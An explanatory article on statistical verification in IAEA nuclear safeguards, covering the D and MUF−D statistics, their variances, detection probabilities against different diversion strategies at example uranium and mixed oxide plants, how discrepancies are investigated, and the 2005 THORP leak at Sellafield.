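If a diverter takes the same small amount from every item, each item can pass its test while the stratum as a whole is short by the goal amount M. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes an invented but realistic enrichment plant that holds natural uranium in 600 cylinders of 8,000 kg each. To reach the goal amount of 10,000 kg, a diverter would have to take 16.7 kg, or 0.21 percent, from each cylinder.

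The best measurement method in this example has a relative standard deviation of 0.2 percent. A cylinder therefore fails the item-by-item test only if it measures at least 0.6 percent, or 48 kg, below its declared content. A cylinder that is really 16.7 kg short fails about 2.5 percent of the time. The example plan includes four of these measurements, so inspectors have about a 10 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

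The average difference is more informative. If the operator reports honestly and the instruments are well calibrated, the operator–inspector differences scatter around zero. Here they scatter around 16.7 kg, and inspectors can test whether the average is too far from zero to be explained by measurement error.

### The D statistic and its variance

If inspectors measure n of the N items in a stratum, and O and I are again the operator's and inspector's values for an item, the D statistic is

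D = N × (sum of O − I over the n items) / n

An average difference of 16.7 kg in a sample of cylinders gives a D of 600 × 16.7, or about 10,000 kg.

To judge a value of D, inspectors need its standard deviation. The simplest model is *additive*, meaning that errors have the same typical size in kilograms whatever an item holds. For an honestly declared item j,

O_j − I_j = R_j + S

where R_j combines the two parties' random errors for that item and S combines their systematic errors, which are the same for every item in the inspection. Averaging over n items divides the variance of the random part by n but leaves S unchanged. Multiplying the average by N multiplies its variance by N², which gives

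Var(D) = N²(σ_R²/n + σ_S²)

where σ_R and σ_S are the standard deviations of R_j and S.

For the cylinders, 0.2 percent of 8,000 kg is 16 kg, all of which Bevill and colleagues treat as random error. The table compares that assumption with one in which random and systematic errors contribute equally, at 11.3 kg each.

| Cylinders measured | Standard deviation of D, all error random | Standard deviation of D, half the variance systematic |
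|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,800 kg | 7,590 kg |
| 40 | 1,520 kg | 6,870 kg |
| 600 | 390 kg | 6,790 kg |

With 40 measurements, a loss of 10,000 kg is more than six standard deviations if all the error is random. If half the variance is systematic, the same loss is only about one and a half standard deviations, and measuring every cylinder in the plant would hardly increase that number.

### When errors grow with the size of the item

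For the multiplicative error model, Burr and colleagues give

Var(D) = (N/n) δ_R² Σμ_j² + T² δ_S² + ((N − n)/n) N σ_μ² δ_S²

where δ_R and δ_S are the relative random and systematic errors, μ_j is the true content of item j, T is the total content of the stratum, and σ_μ is the standard deviation of the contents. If all the items hold the same amount, σ_μ is zero and the formula reduces to the additive one.

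The results differ when contents vary, because large items contribute more than their share of the variance from random error. If two items contain 50 and 150 kg and the random error is 10 percent, their errors have standard deviations of 5 and 15 kg, and the total variance is 25 + 225 = 250 kg². Two items of 100 kg each, with the same total content, would give 200 kg². The last term in the formula arises because a sample may by chance contain unusually large or small items, so the same percentage bias produces a larger or smaller average difference in kilograms. The term is zero when inspectors measure every item.

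The effect is usually modest. Suppose inspectors measure 30 of 100 items that hold 100 kg on average, with a standard deviation of 50 kg, and the random and systematic errors are 10 and 2 percent. The additive formula gives a standard deviation of 271 kg for D and the multiplicative formula gives 286 kg. (Burr and colleagues print 310 for what appears to be the same case, but their formula gives 286.)

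### Comparing D with its standard deviation

Inspectors raise an alarm if D exceeds a chosen multiple of its standard deviation. Burr and colleagues describe a multiple of three. The IAEA manual often uses 1.645, which gives a false alarm probability of 5 percent. The test is one-sided because understating the closing stock would not help a diverter hide a loss.

To test a whole balance area, inspectors add up the D values for receipts and opening stock and subtract those for shipments and closing stock. A diverter who understates receipts or overstates closing stock makes the total negative, so inspectors look for a large negative total.

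Adding and subtracting strata also cancels some systematic error. In the uranium fuel plant, the inspectors' scale has a systematic error of 0.044 percent, or 105 kg for the 240,000 kg of uranium in the powder received. The inspectors use the same scale to weigh the pellets shipped, which contain 238,800 kg of uranium. The error raises or lowers both figures together, so it shifts the balance by only about half a kilogram. Errors in chemical analysis cancel less well because the laboratory uses different methods for powder and pellets.

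The manual works through a test on the plutonium oxide received by the mixed oxide plant. Inspectors compare 96 of the 768 containers and find that the operator's values average 4.68 grams lower than their own. D is 768 × (−0.00468), or −3.6 kg, nearly half a significant quantity. However, its standard deviation is 3.2 kg, so measurement error could easily produce this result. Random errors account for less than 1 kg of that standard deviation, so measuring the other 672 containers would barely reduce it.

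### Why falsifying only some items makes D less predictable

Burr and colleagues simulated a stratum of 200 items with about 1 kg in each, which for illustration could be cans of plutonium. Inspectors measure 22 cans, and D has a standard deviation of 2.4 kg. An alarm threshold of 3.95 kg gives a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If a diverter takes 40 grams from every can, D centres on 8 kg and has a 95 percent chance of exceeding the threshold. The diverter can also take larger amounts from fewer cans.

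If the diverter instead empties eight cans, D depends mainly on how many of them are in the sample, because each emptied can in the sample adds 200/22 × 1 kg, or 9.1 kg.

| Emptied cans in the sample | Chance | D centres on | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.7% | 0 kg | 5% |
| 1 | 39.8% | 9.1 kg | 98% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 18.2 kg | Almost 100% |
| 3 or more | 4.5% | 27.3 kg or more | Almost 100% |

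D still averages 8 kg over all possible samples, but its standard deviation is now 8.3 kg instead of 2.4. Its values cluster around 0, 9 and 18 kg, so they no longer follow a normal distribution. The overall chance of an alarm is 63 percent. An analyst who overlooked the extra variation would put it at 95 percent, and one who used the right standard deviation but assumed a normal distribution would get 69 percent. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, identifies both problems and concludes that ignoring them can make calculated detection probabilities "far too optimistic".

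The IAEA manual allows for the extra variation with a *variance inflation factor*. For planning, it assumes that falsification makes the random part of the variance of D four times as large. If a share p of the items is short by an amount d each, choosing items at random adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance of a single difference. This is largest when the diverter has falsified half the items. The manual sets d at 3.5 times the random standard deviation for this case, which multiplies the variance by 1 + 3.5²/4, or about four. Larger removals can inflate the variance further, as the emptied cans do, but the item-by-item test is good at finding such removals.

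### The uranium plant: 40 measurements are enough

In the uranium fuel plant, systematic errors give D a standard deviation of 296 kg for the whole balance, about a fifth of the 1,500 kg goal amount. With a false alarm probability of 5 percent and the inflation factor of four, 39 measurements give a 95 percent chance of detection, according to the manual. Rounding up in each stratum brings the total to 40.

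The manual divides the measurements among the strata to minimise the variance of D. Strata with more random error get more measurements. The powder and the pellets get eight each, the solid waste gets four, and each of the four scrap and sludge strata gets five. Without the inflation factor, 17 measurements in total would appear enough.

Forty is far fewer than the 96 precise measurements that the item-by-item test needs in the powder alone. Under the manual's procedure, inspectors calculate both sample sizes for each stratum and use the larger, so in the powder the D test requires no extra measurements, only a calculation with results the inspectors already have.

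The plan is much less likely to detect smaller losses. If small falsifications hide a loss of 400 kg, the D test has only a 32 percent chance of raising an alarm.

### The mixed oxide plant: no sample is large enough

The mixed oxide plant receives 1,536 kg of plutonium during the balance period, so its goal amount of 8 kg is about 0.5 percent of receipts, close to the 0.6 percent in the uranium plant. But the standard deviation of its systematic errors is 4.9 kg, or 0.3 percent of receipts, compared with 0.1 percent in the uranium plant. The goal amount is therefore only 1.6 times that standard deviation.

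The table uses the manual's formula, its inflation factor of four and a false alarm probability of 5 percent.

| Measurements in the whole plant | Chance of detecting 1,500 kg in the uranium plant | Chance of detecting 8 kg in the mixed oxide plant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 33% |
| 40 | 95% | 40% |
| 100 | 99% | 44% |
| 240 | Almost 100% | 47% |
| No limit | Almost 100% | 49% |

The detection probabilities for the mixed oxide plant, although low, are still slightly too high. The alarm threshold there is above 8 kg, so extra variation in D makes an alarm more likely. If the diverter took the same small share from every item, there would be no extra variation, and 40 measurements would have a 36 percent chance of detecting the loss rather than a 40 percent chance.

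With 427 measurements and a false alarm probability of 2.5 percent, the manual's calculated probability of detecting a 5 kg loss is 0.17. A different plan, with 287 samples for analysis and 653 weighings, gives the same result. Under that plan, inspectors would raise an alarm only if the discrepancy exceeded 10.2 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. Removing all random error would lower the threshold only to 9.6 kg.

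For a 95 percent chance of detection with a 5 percent false alarm probability, the loss has to be at least 3.3 times the standard deviation of D. Even with unlimited measurements, this minimum is about 16 kg in this plant, or two significant quantities. To detect a loss of 8 kg with the same probabilities, the operator and inspectors would have to halve their combined systematic error.

About two-thirds of the systematic variance comes from the inspectors' own measurements, so they can reduce some of it without the operator's help. One way is to send samples to several laboratories, whose separate biases partly average out. This reduces the part of the systematic error that stays constant within a laboratory or a short period, but longer-lasting errors remain. By the manual's calculations, using up to four laboratories for the uranium plant lowers the first part from 181 to 123 kg. In the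 mixed oxide plant, using three laboratories for the plutonium oxide, each analysing samples under two sets of conditions, lowers it only from 3.2 to 2.9 kg.

### Using D together with item-by-item tests

The D test and the item-by-item tests have different weaknesses, even when inspectors apply them to the same measurements. The table uses the earlier example of a store of 200 plutonium cans, with 22 measured and 8 kg missing. It assumes that the measurement error in grams does not depend on how much is missing from a can.

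| Taken from each can | Cans falsified | Detection by item-by-item tests | Detection by the D test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (1 kg) | 8 | 62% | 63% |
| 500 g | 16 | 86% | 73% |
| 200 g | 40 | 98% | 84% |
| 100 g | 80 | 74% | 90% |
| 40 g | 200 | 25% | 95% |

A diverter who faces only item-by-item tests will take 40 grams from every can and have a 75 percent chance of escaping detection. If inspectors also apply the D test, the chance of detection in each row is at least the higher of the two figures, so the lowest chance in the table rises from 25 to about 63 percent. The diverter's best choice is then to empty eight cans. Inspectors can counter that by running a quick test on more cans. The sample size formula gives 63 cans for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the empty ones. Using the item-by-item tests and the D test together raises the chance of a false alarm from 5 percent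 for D alone to at most 8 percent.

In *Optimal Tests for Verification Sampling Plans*, Krieger and Avenhaus (2019) used mathematical analysis and simulation to compare plans that use item-by-item tests alone, the D test alone, and both together. In *The effectiveness of sampling plans*, Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2023) analysed the combined detection probability for single strata when a D test is added to the IAEA's usual item-by-item tests on the same items. They added the D test because it is better at detecting bias defects.

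Krieger and colleagues also asked whether inspectors who use both tests could measure fewer items and still reach the required detection probability. The example suggests the reduction would come from precise measurements. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting 40 grams missing from every can, inspectors would need about 225 measurements using item-by-item tests alone, more than there are cans in the store, but 22 using the D test.

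## Combining the operator's balance with the inspector's differences

Inspectors cannot detect a loss with the D test if the operator's records have not been falsified, or with MUF if false entries cover the loss. A diverter can therefore hide part of the loss in each, keeping both within their measurement errors. Inspectors can combine the two parts by subtracting D from MUF.

The IAEA manual illustrates this with an example plant that starts with 1,000 units, receives 500 and ships 800, and from which a diverter has removed 100. The table assumes that the inspectors measure everything and that there are no measurement errors.

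| What the operator's books show | MUF | D | MUF−D |
|---|---|---|---|
| True figures, with closing stock at 600 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Closing stock at 700 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Shipments at 820, closing stock at 630 | 50 | −50 | 100 |
| Opening stock at 900, closing stock at 600 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Opening stock at 900, closing stock at 560 | 40 | −60 | 100 |

Inspectors subtract the differences for shipments and closing stock when they calculate D. In the third row, the operator has overstated shipments by 20 and closing stock by 30, so D is −20 − 30 = −50. MUF is 1,000 + 500 − 820 − 630 = 50, so MUF − D is 50 − (−50) = 100. In the last row, the understated opening stock contributes −100 to D and the understated closing stock contributes +40.

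MUF is the operator's balance, and D is the operator's balance minus the inspectors' balance, so MUF−D equals the inspectors' balance. That is 1,000 + 500 − 800 − 600 = 100 in every row, whatever the operator wrote down. If the inspectors measure only a sample, MUF−D varies with the items they choose, but it still averages 100.

### Material that inspectors never had a chance to measure

This works only if the inspectors had access to the material. Suppose the diverter takes the 100 units before the inspectors measure the opening stock. The books list 1,000, the inspectors find 900, and the operator later records the true closing stock of 600. MUF is 100 and D is +100, so MUF−D is zero. That is correct, because nothing disappeared during this period, but inspectors have to look for the loss in the previous balance.

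Unrecorded receipts are harder to find. If a shipment of 50 units arrives and the operator removes it without entering it in the books, the inspectors' sample cannot include it. Both parties' figures then show receipts of 500, and MUF−D is again zero. The shipper's records would still show 550, so the manual recommends also using other statistics, such as shipper/receiver differences.

### Why the variance of MUF is subtracted

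To decide whether MUF−D is too large, inspectors need its variance. The manual's formula is

V(MUF−D) = V(D) − V(MUF) + 2V₀

where V₀ is the part of the variance of MUF that comes from systematic errors common to both parties. The minus sign looks wrong at first, because combining two uncertain numbers usually adds their variances. But MUF and D both contain the operator's errors. If the operator's scale overstates receipts by 5 kg, MUF is 5 kg too high and so is D, and the error disappears when inspectors subtract one from the other.

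The formula can be derived from a single stratum of N received items, of which inspectors measure n. Let c be a systematic error that both parties share, S_O and S_I their separate systematic errors, and R_O and R_I their random errors for each item. Then

error in MUF = N(c + S_O) + sum of R_O over all N items

error in D = N(S_O − S_I) + (N/n) × sum of (R_O − R_I) over the n measured items

The shared error c cancels out of D, but the operator's own errors appear in both lines. Their contribution to the covariance of MUF and D is N² times the variance of S_O, plus N times the variance of R_O. This is the whole variance of MUF except for the part due to c, so

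cov(MUF, D) = V(MUF) − V₀

The variance of a difference between two quantities is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance:

V(MUF−D) = V(MUF) + V(D) − 2[V(MUF) − V₀] = V(D) − V(MUF) + 2V₀

The manual applies the formula to its two example plants, using the measurements from a worked inspection of each.

| | Uranium fuel plant | Mixed oxide plant |
|---|---|---|
| V(MUF) | 45,010 kg² | 10.7 kg² |
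| V(D) | 85,993 kg² | 27.3 kg² |
| V₀ | 0 | 2.2 kg² |
| V(MUF−D) | 40,983 kg² | 21.0 kg² |
| Standard deviation of MUF−D | 202 kg | 4.6 kg |
| Alarm threshold for a 5 percent false alarm probability | 333 kg | 7.5 kg |

In the uranium plant, MUF−D is more precise than either MUF, which has a standard deviation of 212 kg, or D, which has one of 293 kg. In the mixed oxide plant, MUF has a standard deviation of 3.3 kg, and MUF−D is less precise than MUF because the inspectors' systematic errors are larger than the operator's.

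*Materials Accounting and International Safeguards for MOX Facilities* (Pillay, Picard and Hafer, 1989) reports a much wider gap for an automated mixed oxide (MOX) production line designed for about 2.5 tonnes of plutonium a year, where the standard deviation of MUF−D was more than five times that of MUF. One reason was that inspectors relied on radiation measurements, which were less precise than the operator's chemical analyses. Another was the material that stayed in storage throughout the period. The operator records the same value for a stored can in the opening and closing stock, apart from a correction for radioactive decay, so any error in that value cancels out of MUF. Inspectors cannot assume that the can is still full, so they have to include it in their sampling, which adds to the uncertainty of D.

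Pillay and colleagues divided the variance of MUF−D into three parts. The first is the variance the inspectors' own balance would have if they measured every item, and no sampling plan can reduce it. The second comes from measuring only a sample. It shrinks as the sample grows, but each additional item reduces it by less. The third arises only if someone has falsified items.

### One test or two

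Suppose MUF in the mixed oxide plant is 4.2 kg and D is −3.6 kg. With a 5 percent false alarm probability for each test, MUF would have to exceed 5.4 kg to raise an alarm, and D would have to be below −8.6 kg, so neither test raises one. But MUF−D is 7.8 kg, which is above its threshold of 7.5 kg.

The IAEA manual uses the same figures to calculate a 90 percent confidence interval, a range that should include the true value nine times out of ten. The interval runs from 0.3 to 15.4 kg, so the balance probably does not close, but the inspectors cannot say whether the gap is larger or smaller than the goal amount of 8 kg. In a similar example for the uranium plant, MUF−D is 32.6 kg of uranium-235 and the 95 percent interval runs from 21.2 to 44.0 kg. That gap is clearly above zero and well below the goal amount of 75 kg.

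The next table compares the two approaches for a loss of 500 kg in the uranium plant, using the variances above. The two separate tests each have a false alarm probability of 2.5 percent, so their combined probability is at most 5 percent, the same as for the MUF−D test. The calculation assumes that the diverter falsifies every item equally, which leaves the variance of D unchanged.

| How the diverter hides 500 kg | Separate tests on MUF and D | One test on MUF−D |
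|---|---|---|
| All in honest books | 68% | 80% |
| Half in honest books, half by small falsifications | 35% | 80% |
| All by small falsifications | 42% | 80% |

The separate tests do worst in the middle row, where the diverter keeps each half of the loss well below its threshold. MUF−D also does better than the separate tests in the last row, even though MUF averages zero there. MUF still contains the operator's measurement errors, which are also part of D, so subtracting D from MUF removes those errors and makes the falsification easier to distinguish from measurement error.

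Avenhaus (1981) compared the pair of tests with the optimum test at a fixed overall false alarm probability in *Nuclear Material Accountancy and Data verification (The MUF-D-Problem)*. Avenhaus and Leitner (1983) reported in *Verification of the Near Real Time Accountancy Data* that earlier papers had shown MUF−D to be the optimal basis for testing a single balance period under suitable assumptions.

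If inspectors knew how the diverter had split the loss between MUF and D, they could detect it more often by giving more weight to one of them. Because they don't know, the diverter can use whichever one they give less weight. MUF−D gives every missing kilogram equal weight, so its detection probability is the same for every split if the variance stays constant. There is also one split against which no other test does better than MUF−D, so no other test can guarantee a higher minimum detection probability. In that split, small falsifications hide the whole loss in the uranium plant and about 89 percent of it in the mixed oxide plant.

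### The likelihood ratio test

In *The Use of (D,MUF) and Maximum-Likelihood Methods for Detecting Falsification and Diversion*, Goldman and Beedgen (1982) proposed combining the figures with a *likelihood ratio test* instead. The test compares how well two explanations fit the measurements. The first is that nobody has removed or falsified anything, and the second is whatever combination of removal and falsification fits best. The test raises an alarm if the second fits much better.

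In their model, both parties measure all the material. If d is the amount removed and f the amount hidden by false entries, the operator's balance averages d − f and the inspectors' balance averages d. The table shows the chance of detecting a 3 kg loss if each party's balance has a standard deviation of 1 kg and the false alarm probability is 5 percent. The MUF−D column is calculated directly, because MUF−D in this model is the inspectors' balance.

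| Hidden by false entries | Separate tests | Likelihood ratio test | MUF−D test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 99% | 91% |
| 1 kg | 53% | 94% | 91% |
| 2 kg | 38% | 88% | 91% |
| 3 kg | 62% | 85% | 91% |

(For the separate tests, a direct calculation with equal false alarm probabilities gives about 61 percent in the second row and 46 percent in the third. The ranking of the tests stays the same.)

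The likelihood ratio test does better than the separate tests in every row, and its advantage is largest when the diverter combines both methods. It also does better than MUF−D when most of the loss appears in the operator's balance, but worse when false entries hide most of it. This fits the argument for MUF−D, whose lowest detection probability is 91 percent, compared with 85 percent for the likelihood ratio test.

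That guarantee is less useful when inspectors measure much less precisely than the operator. If the inspectors' standard deviation is 4 kg instead of 1 kg, the MUF−D test has only a 19 percent chance of detecting the 3 kg loss, however the diverter hides it. The likelihood ratio test has an 83 percent chance if the diverter falsifies no records and a 13 percent chance if the diverter falsifies them to hide the whole loss. Using MUF−D alone would therefore raise the chance of detection by six percentage points when the whole loss is hidden, but lower it by 64 points when none of it is.

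Goldman and Beedgen also considered a case in which the operator's balance shows a loss of 3 kg and the inspectors' balance shows a gain of 3 kg. The separate tests raise an alarm because of the operator's figure. The likelihood ratio test does not, and a test on MUF−D, which is −3 kg, would not either. They thought this case was probably less worrying than a loss in the inspectors' own figures, but an inspector would presumably still want to know why the two balances differ by 6 kg.

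Avenhaus and Nakicenovic (1975), in *Material Accountability and Its Verification*, gave one practical reason to test the operator's balance and the inspector's differences separately. They argued that a safeguards authority would want to know which test had raised the alarm, because that gives an immediate idea of where the error, loss or diversion lies. A combined statistic does not show this. The IAEA manual uses MUF−D for the main decision and supplements it with tests on individual strata, partly to help find the cause of an alarm. With so many supplementary tests, a few will be positive by chance, and the manual advises inspectors not to be unduly concerned when this happens.

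The sources differ on how carefully inspectors who use separate tests must allow for the correlation between MUF and D. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic found that ignoring it made almost no difference at a spent-fuel reprocessing plant near Buffalo, New York, but according to the manual, ignoring it can lead to completely wrong conclusions. In the 500 kg example, treating the tests as independent would lower the result in the middle row from 35 to 32 percent.

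### Detection against the diverter's best plan

The MUF−D test is poor at detecting a few containers with large amounts missing. The manual's method therefore combines it with the item-by-item tests and searches for the diversion plan most likely to escape detection.

Let a be the share of the goal amount that the diverter takes through large and medium falsifications. The item-by-item tests miss this share with probability beta^a. The diverter also has to escape the MUF−D test, which covers the rest of the loss, so

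P(miss) = beta^a × P(MUF−D test misses the rest)

For the uranium plant, the manual assumes the plan with 40 precise measurements, which gives MUF−D a standard deviation of about 305 kg and an alarm threshold of about 500 kg. These values are higher than those given earlier because the worked inspection involved more measurements. For example, inspectors weighed 36 powder containers, compared with eight in the plan. Beta and the false alarm probability are both 0.05. For the mixed oxide plant, the manual uses the standard deviation of 4.6 kg from the worked inspection, with a beta of 0.20 and a false alarm probability of 0.025.

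| Share taken through large and medium falsifications | Detection of 1,500 kg in the uranium plant | Detection of 8 kg in the mixed oxide plant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 41% |
| 30 percent | 95% | 53% |
| 50 percent | 93% | 61% |
| 70 percent | 93% | 70% |
| All | 95% | 80% |

In the uranium plant, the diverter does best by taking 1,050 kg from containers with falsified records and the other 450 kg without falsifying any records. The item-by-item tests then have a 12 percent chance of missing the falsified containers, and the MUF−D test has a 57 percent chance of missing the 450 kg. The chance of escaping both is 7 percent, so the detection probability is 93 percent. This probability hardly changes when the share taken from falsified containers is anywhere between 50 and 80 percent, so a diverter who misjudges the best split loses very little.

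In the mixed oxide plant, the diverter's best strategy is to falsify nothing. The alarm threshold for MUF−D is 9.0 kg, so the diverter could take the entire goal amount without falsifying any records and still have a 59 percent chance of not triggering an alarm. Falsifying items would only add the risk that an inspector picks one of them. More item-by-item checks would not help, because there would be no falsified items to find. Inspectors could even let beta rise from 0.20 to 0.34 before the diverter had any reason to falsify items.

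The detection probabilities at the two plants differ mainly because of how the goal amount compares with the measurement error. The goal amount is 4.9 standard deviations of MUF−D in the uranium plant (1,500 kg) but only 1.7 in the mixed oxide plant (8 kg). The mixed oxide plant's stricter false alarm probability accounts for a smaller part of the gap. If that plant also used 5 percent, its detection probability would rise from 41 to 54 percent. Eliminating the random error in D would reduce its standard deviation only from 4.6 to 4.2 kg. The standard deviation would have to be about 2.4 kg for the MUF−D test to have a 95 percent chance of detecting 8 kg with a 5 percent false alarm probability.

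According to the manual, separate tests on MUF and D would do worse in both plants. Combined with the same item-by-item tests, they would have about a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss in the uranium plant and a 23 percent chance in the mixed oxide plant. The diverter's best plan there is to take about 4 kg without falsifying the records and hide another 4 kg through small falsifications.

### How falsification changes the odds

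The MUF−D test's chance of detecting a loss can depend on how the diverter splits the loss between MUF and falsification, because falsifying only some items makes D more variable. For the uranium plant, the manual considers a diverter who takes 900 kg, lets part of the loss show up in MUF, and hides the rest through small falsifications. The test has an 89 percent chance of detecting the loss if the falsified part is 100 kg, and an 84 percent chance if it is 400 kg.

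Extra variation helps the diverter only if the loss is above the alarm threshold. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Goeres (1983), in *Sampling for the Verification of Materials Balances*, found the same pattern for the D test in a German plant that made highly enriched uranium fuel. The diverter did better to falsify some of the items if the detection probability was above 50 percent, and all of them if it was below.

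These calculations also assume that MUF−D follows a normal distribution. The warning in *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* about this assumption applies to MUF−D as well as to D. If the inspectors' sample from the store of 200 plutonium cans includes none of the eight empty ones, D averages zero. MUF also averages zero if the books still list the cans as full, so MUF−D gives no sign of the missing 8 kg, even if all measurements are perfect. The manual largely avoids the problem by leaving such large removals to the item-by-item tests.

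### Several balance periods in a row

A diverter can also spread a loss over time. Suppose a plant closes its balance every quarter and a diverter removes 2 kg of plutonium each quarter. The stocktakings at the start and end of a quarter each add 2 kg² to the variance of MUF−D, and the receipts and shipments in between add 1 kg². The variance for the quarter is therefore 5 kg², and the standard deviation is 2.2 kg. With a 5 percent false alarm probability, a test on a single quarter has only a 23 percent chance of detecting the 2 kg loss.

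Adding up the four quarterly values gives a total loss of 8 kg. The closing stock of one quarter is the opening stock of the next, so the errors in the three stocktakings during the year cancel out. If errors in receipts and shipments are independent from quarter to quarter, the variance of the total is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 kg², and the chance of detection is 88 percent. If the same systematic error affects receipts and shipments all year, the variance is 20 kg² and the chance falls to 56 percent.

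With an annual total, most of the plutonium would be gone before the inspectors did the test. A sequential test updates a running total after each period and can raise an alarm as soon as the total crosses a limit. Page's test, for example, resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero, so that earlier gains cannot hide a later loss. *International safeguards for a MOX facility*, a report from Los Alamos National Laboratory, developed the theory for sequences of MUF−D values and concluded that many of the methods for sequences of MUF could be adapted. Analysts have to allow for the correlation between successive values, because each stocktaking ends one period and begins the next.

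A sequence also contains information that MUF−D leaves out. In the earlier example, 600 units remain at the plant but the operator has recorded a closing stock of 700, so the next year's books open at 700. That year the plant receives and ships 500 units, and nobody removes any more. If the operator now records the true closing stock of 600, MUF is 100 and D is +100, so MUF−D is zero. This is correct for the second year, but inspectors who looked only at MUF−D would overlook the 100 units in MUF. To keep MUF at zero, the operator would have to repeat the false entry at every stocktaking, and each repetition would give the inspectors another chance to find it.

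Avenhaus and Leitner accounted for such links between periods and found that MUF−D is no longer the best statistic for a sequence. A combination of MUF and D, weighted according to their variances, has a higher overall probability of detecting a diversion. They noted that inspectors must still balance this probability against the time it takes to detect a loss.

Even a good sequential test cannot make up for imprecise measurements. For the automated mixed oxide line, Pillay and colleagues concluded that unfalsified operator data would reveal sudden and gradual losses very well, but that inspectors would be much less able to detect falsified data.

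## Investigating a discrepancy and what past cases turned out to be

When a test raises an alarm, inspectors know that the figures disagree by more than measurement error should allow, but not yet why. Investigators usually start with cheap checks on paper and work towards the most expensive step, stopping the plant and cleaning it out.

### The steps after an alarm

Inspectors first redo the arithmetic and trace the largest entries to their source documents. The size of the gap can suggest its cause. Swapping digits always produces an error divisible by nine. For example, entering a cylinder at 1,251 kg instead of 1,521 kg leaves a gap of 270 kg, or 9 × 30. A gap equal to the content of one container suggests that the operator left a container off the list or entered it twice, which a recount can settle quickly.

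Inspectors then remeasure the suspect items. Suppose a detector with an error of 5 percent shows a container to be 16 percent short, just over the alarm threshold. If the container is full and the error was random, a second reading has only about a 1 in 700 chance of crossing the threshold again. But if the detector was badly calibrated that day, the second reading will have the same error, so it is better to remeasure with another instrument or in a laboratory.

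The IAEA manual also includes tests of whether the differences from an inspection follow a normal distribution, occur in random order and have the expected variance. If the first 50 differences scatter around zero and the next 50 around 3 percent, for example, inspectors can look for something that changed in between, such as a calibration.

If a defect is real, inspectors need to know how many more there are. Suppose they check 46 of the 360 containers in the mixed oxide store and find one empty. In proportion, the store would have about eight empty containers, or 3 kg of missing plutonium. This estimate is very uncertain, because the inspectors may have picked the only empty container, or there could be as many as 33 at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If there were 33, a sample of 46 would still include no more than one of them about 6 percent of the time, so the inspectors can rule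 out only higher numbers. The loss could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to 12.4 kg, a range that includes the goal amount of 8 kg.

A follow-up sample narrows this range. If the inspectors check another 100 containers at random and find no more empty ones, the upper limit falls from 33 containers to nine, or 3.4 kg. They may also check containers that have something in common with the empty one, such as the same delivery date or shelf. They should count those separately, because a targeted search may find more defects than a random one and so inflate the estimate for the whole store.

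If every item is in order but material unaccounted for (MUF) is still too large, investigators look in places that the stocktaking missed. They scan pipes, filters and waste drums with radiation detectors, then take equipment apart and clean it. Cleaning is a good test of whether hold-up, or material stuck in the equipment, explains the gap, because recovered material reappears in the accounts and stolen material would not. Suppose MUF is 5 kg of plutonium in one period and staff then recover 4 kg from the equipment. The recovered plutonium is counted in the next period's closing stock but was not in its opening stock, so that period's MUF is −4 kg and the total over both periods is 1 kg.

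Finally, investigators add up what they have found and decide whether it explains the difference. Recovered material that they have weighed is strong evidence. An estimate is much weaker if the person making it already knew the size of the difference, because they could easily choose assumptions that explain it.

### A leak: THORP, 2005

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield, in north-west England, dissolved spent reactor fuel in nitric acid to recover its uranium and plutonium. It opened in 1994 and processed more than 5,700 tonnes of fuel in about a decade. The IAEA and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, had a continuous presence there and used their own instruments.

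*The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006) describes how the plant accounted for its nuclear material. When fuel arrived, the operator calculated its uranium and plutonium content from records of its time in the reactor. The first measurement came after the fuel was dissolved, when staff mixed, sampled and weighed the liquid in one of two accountancy tanks. The difference between the calculated and measured amounts, called the shipper/receiver difference, normally stayed within 0.45 percent in either direction, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

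The broken pipe fed one of these tanks, so the liquid escaped just before it could be measured. Accounts for the rest of the plant started from the tank measurement, so they could still have balanced. Among the nuclear material accounts, only the comparison with the reactor calculations could reveal the loss.

The table is based on the magazine's account of the operator's internal inquiry. A campaign is the processing of one customer's fuel, and a sump is a low point in the floor where leaked liquid collects.

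| Date | In the accounts | In the plant |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | First figure for campaign A: 0.59 percent | Sump sample has 50 g of uranium per litre |
| November 2004 | | Sample from a second sump has 9 g per litre |
| 15 January 2005 | | Sump level rises by 8 cm and the temperature by 3°C |
| February 2005 | | Second sump has 61 g per litre |
| 17 March 2005 | Campaign B: 3 percent | |
| 13–14 April 2005 | Final figures for campaigns A and C: 3.9 and 9 percent | |
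| 18 April 2005 | Balance puts the loss at about 19 tonnes of uranium | |
| 20 April 2005 | | Camera inspection finds the liquid |

An independent check confirmed the 3 percent difference in March, but staff blamed the complexity of the calculation and kept the plant running. Five days later, preliminary figures for campaign C showed no significant loss, which seemed to confirm that the problem was a mistake in campaign B. Checking the calculation first was reasonable because it took little effort, but staff kept assuming there was a calculation error even though nobody had found one. The liquid on the floor was found 34 days after the first clear discrepancy.

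About 83,000 litres had leaked. Livens and Bodel's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* says the liquid contained 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium (20 significant quantities). World Nuclear News attributes the same figures to the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator. Liquid entering the accountancy tanks normally contained 250 g of uranium per litre, so 83,000 litres would hold about 21 tonnes. The accounts had therefore given an estimate of the loss within about 15 percent of the regulator's figure before anyone saw the leak. But they could not show whether the uranium had leaked, gone to another tank or left the site.

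The accounts were also slow. The leak may have begun in July 2004, nine months before its discovery. Livens and Bodel note that the calculations could take more than a month after a campaign ended, and that they were not designed to monitor the plant. The safety case assumed that other systems would detect such a leak within days.

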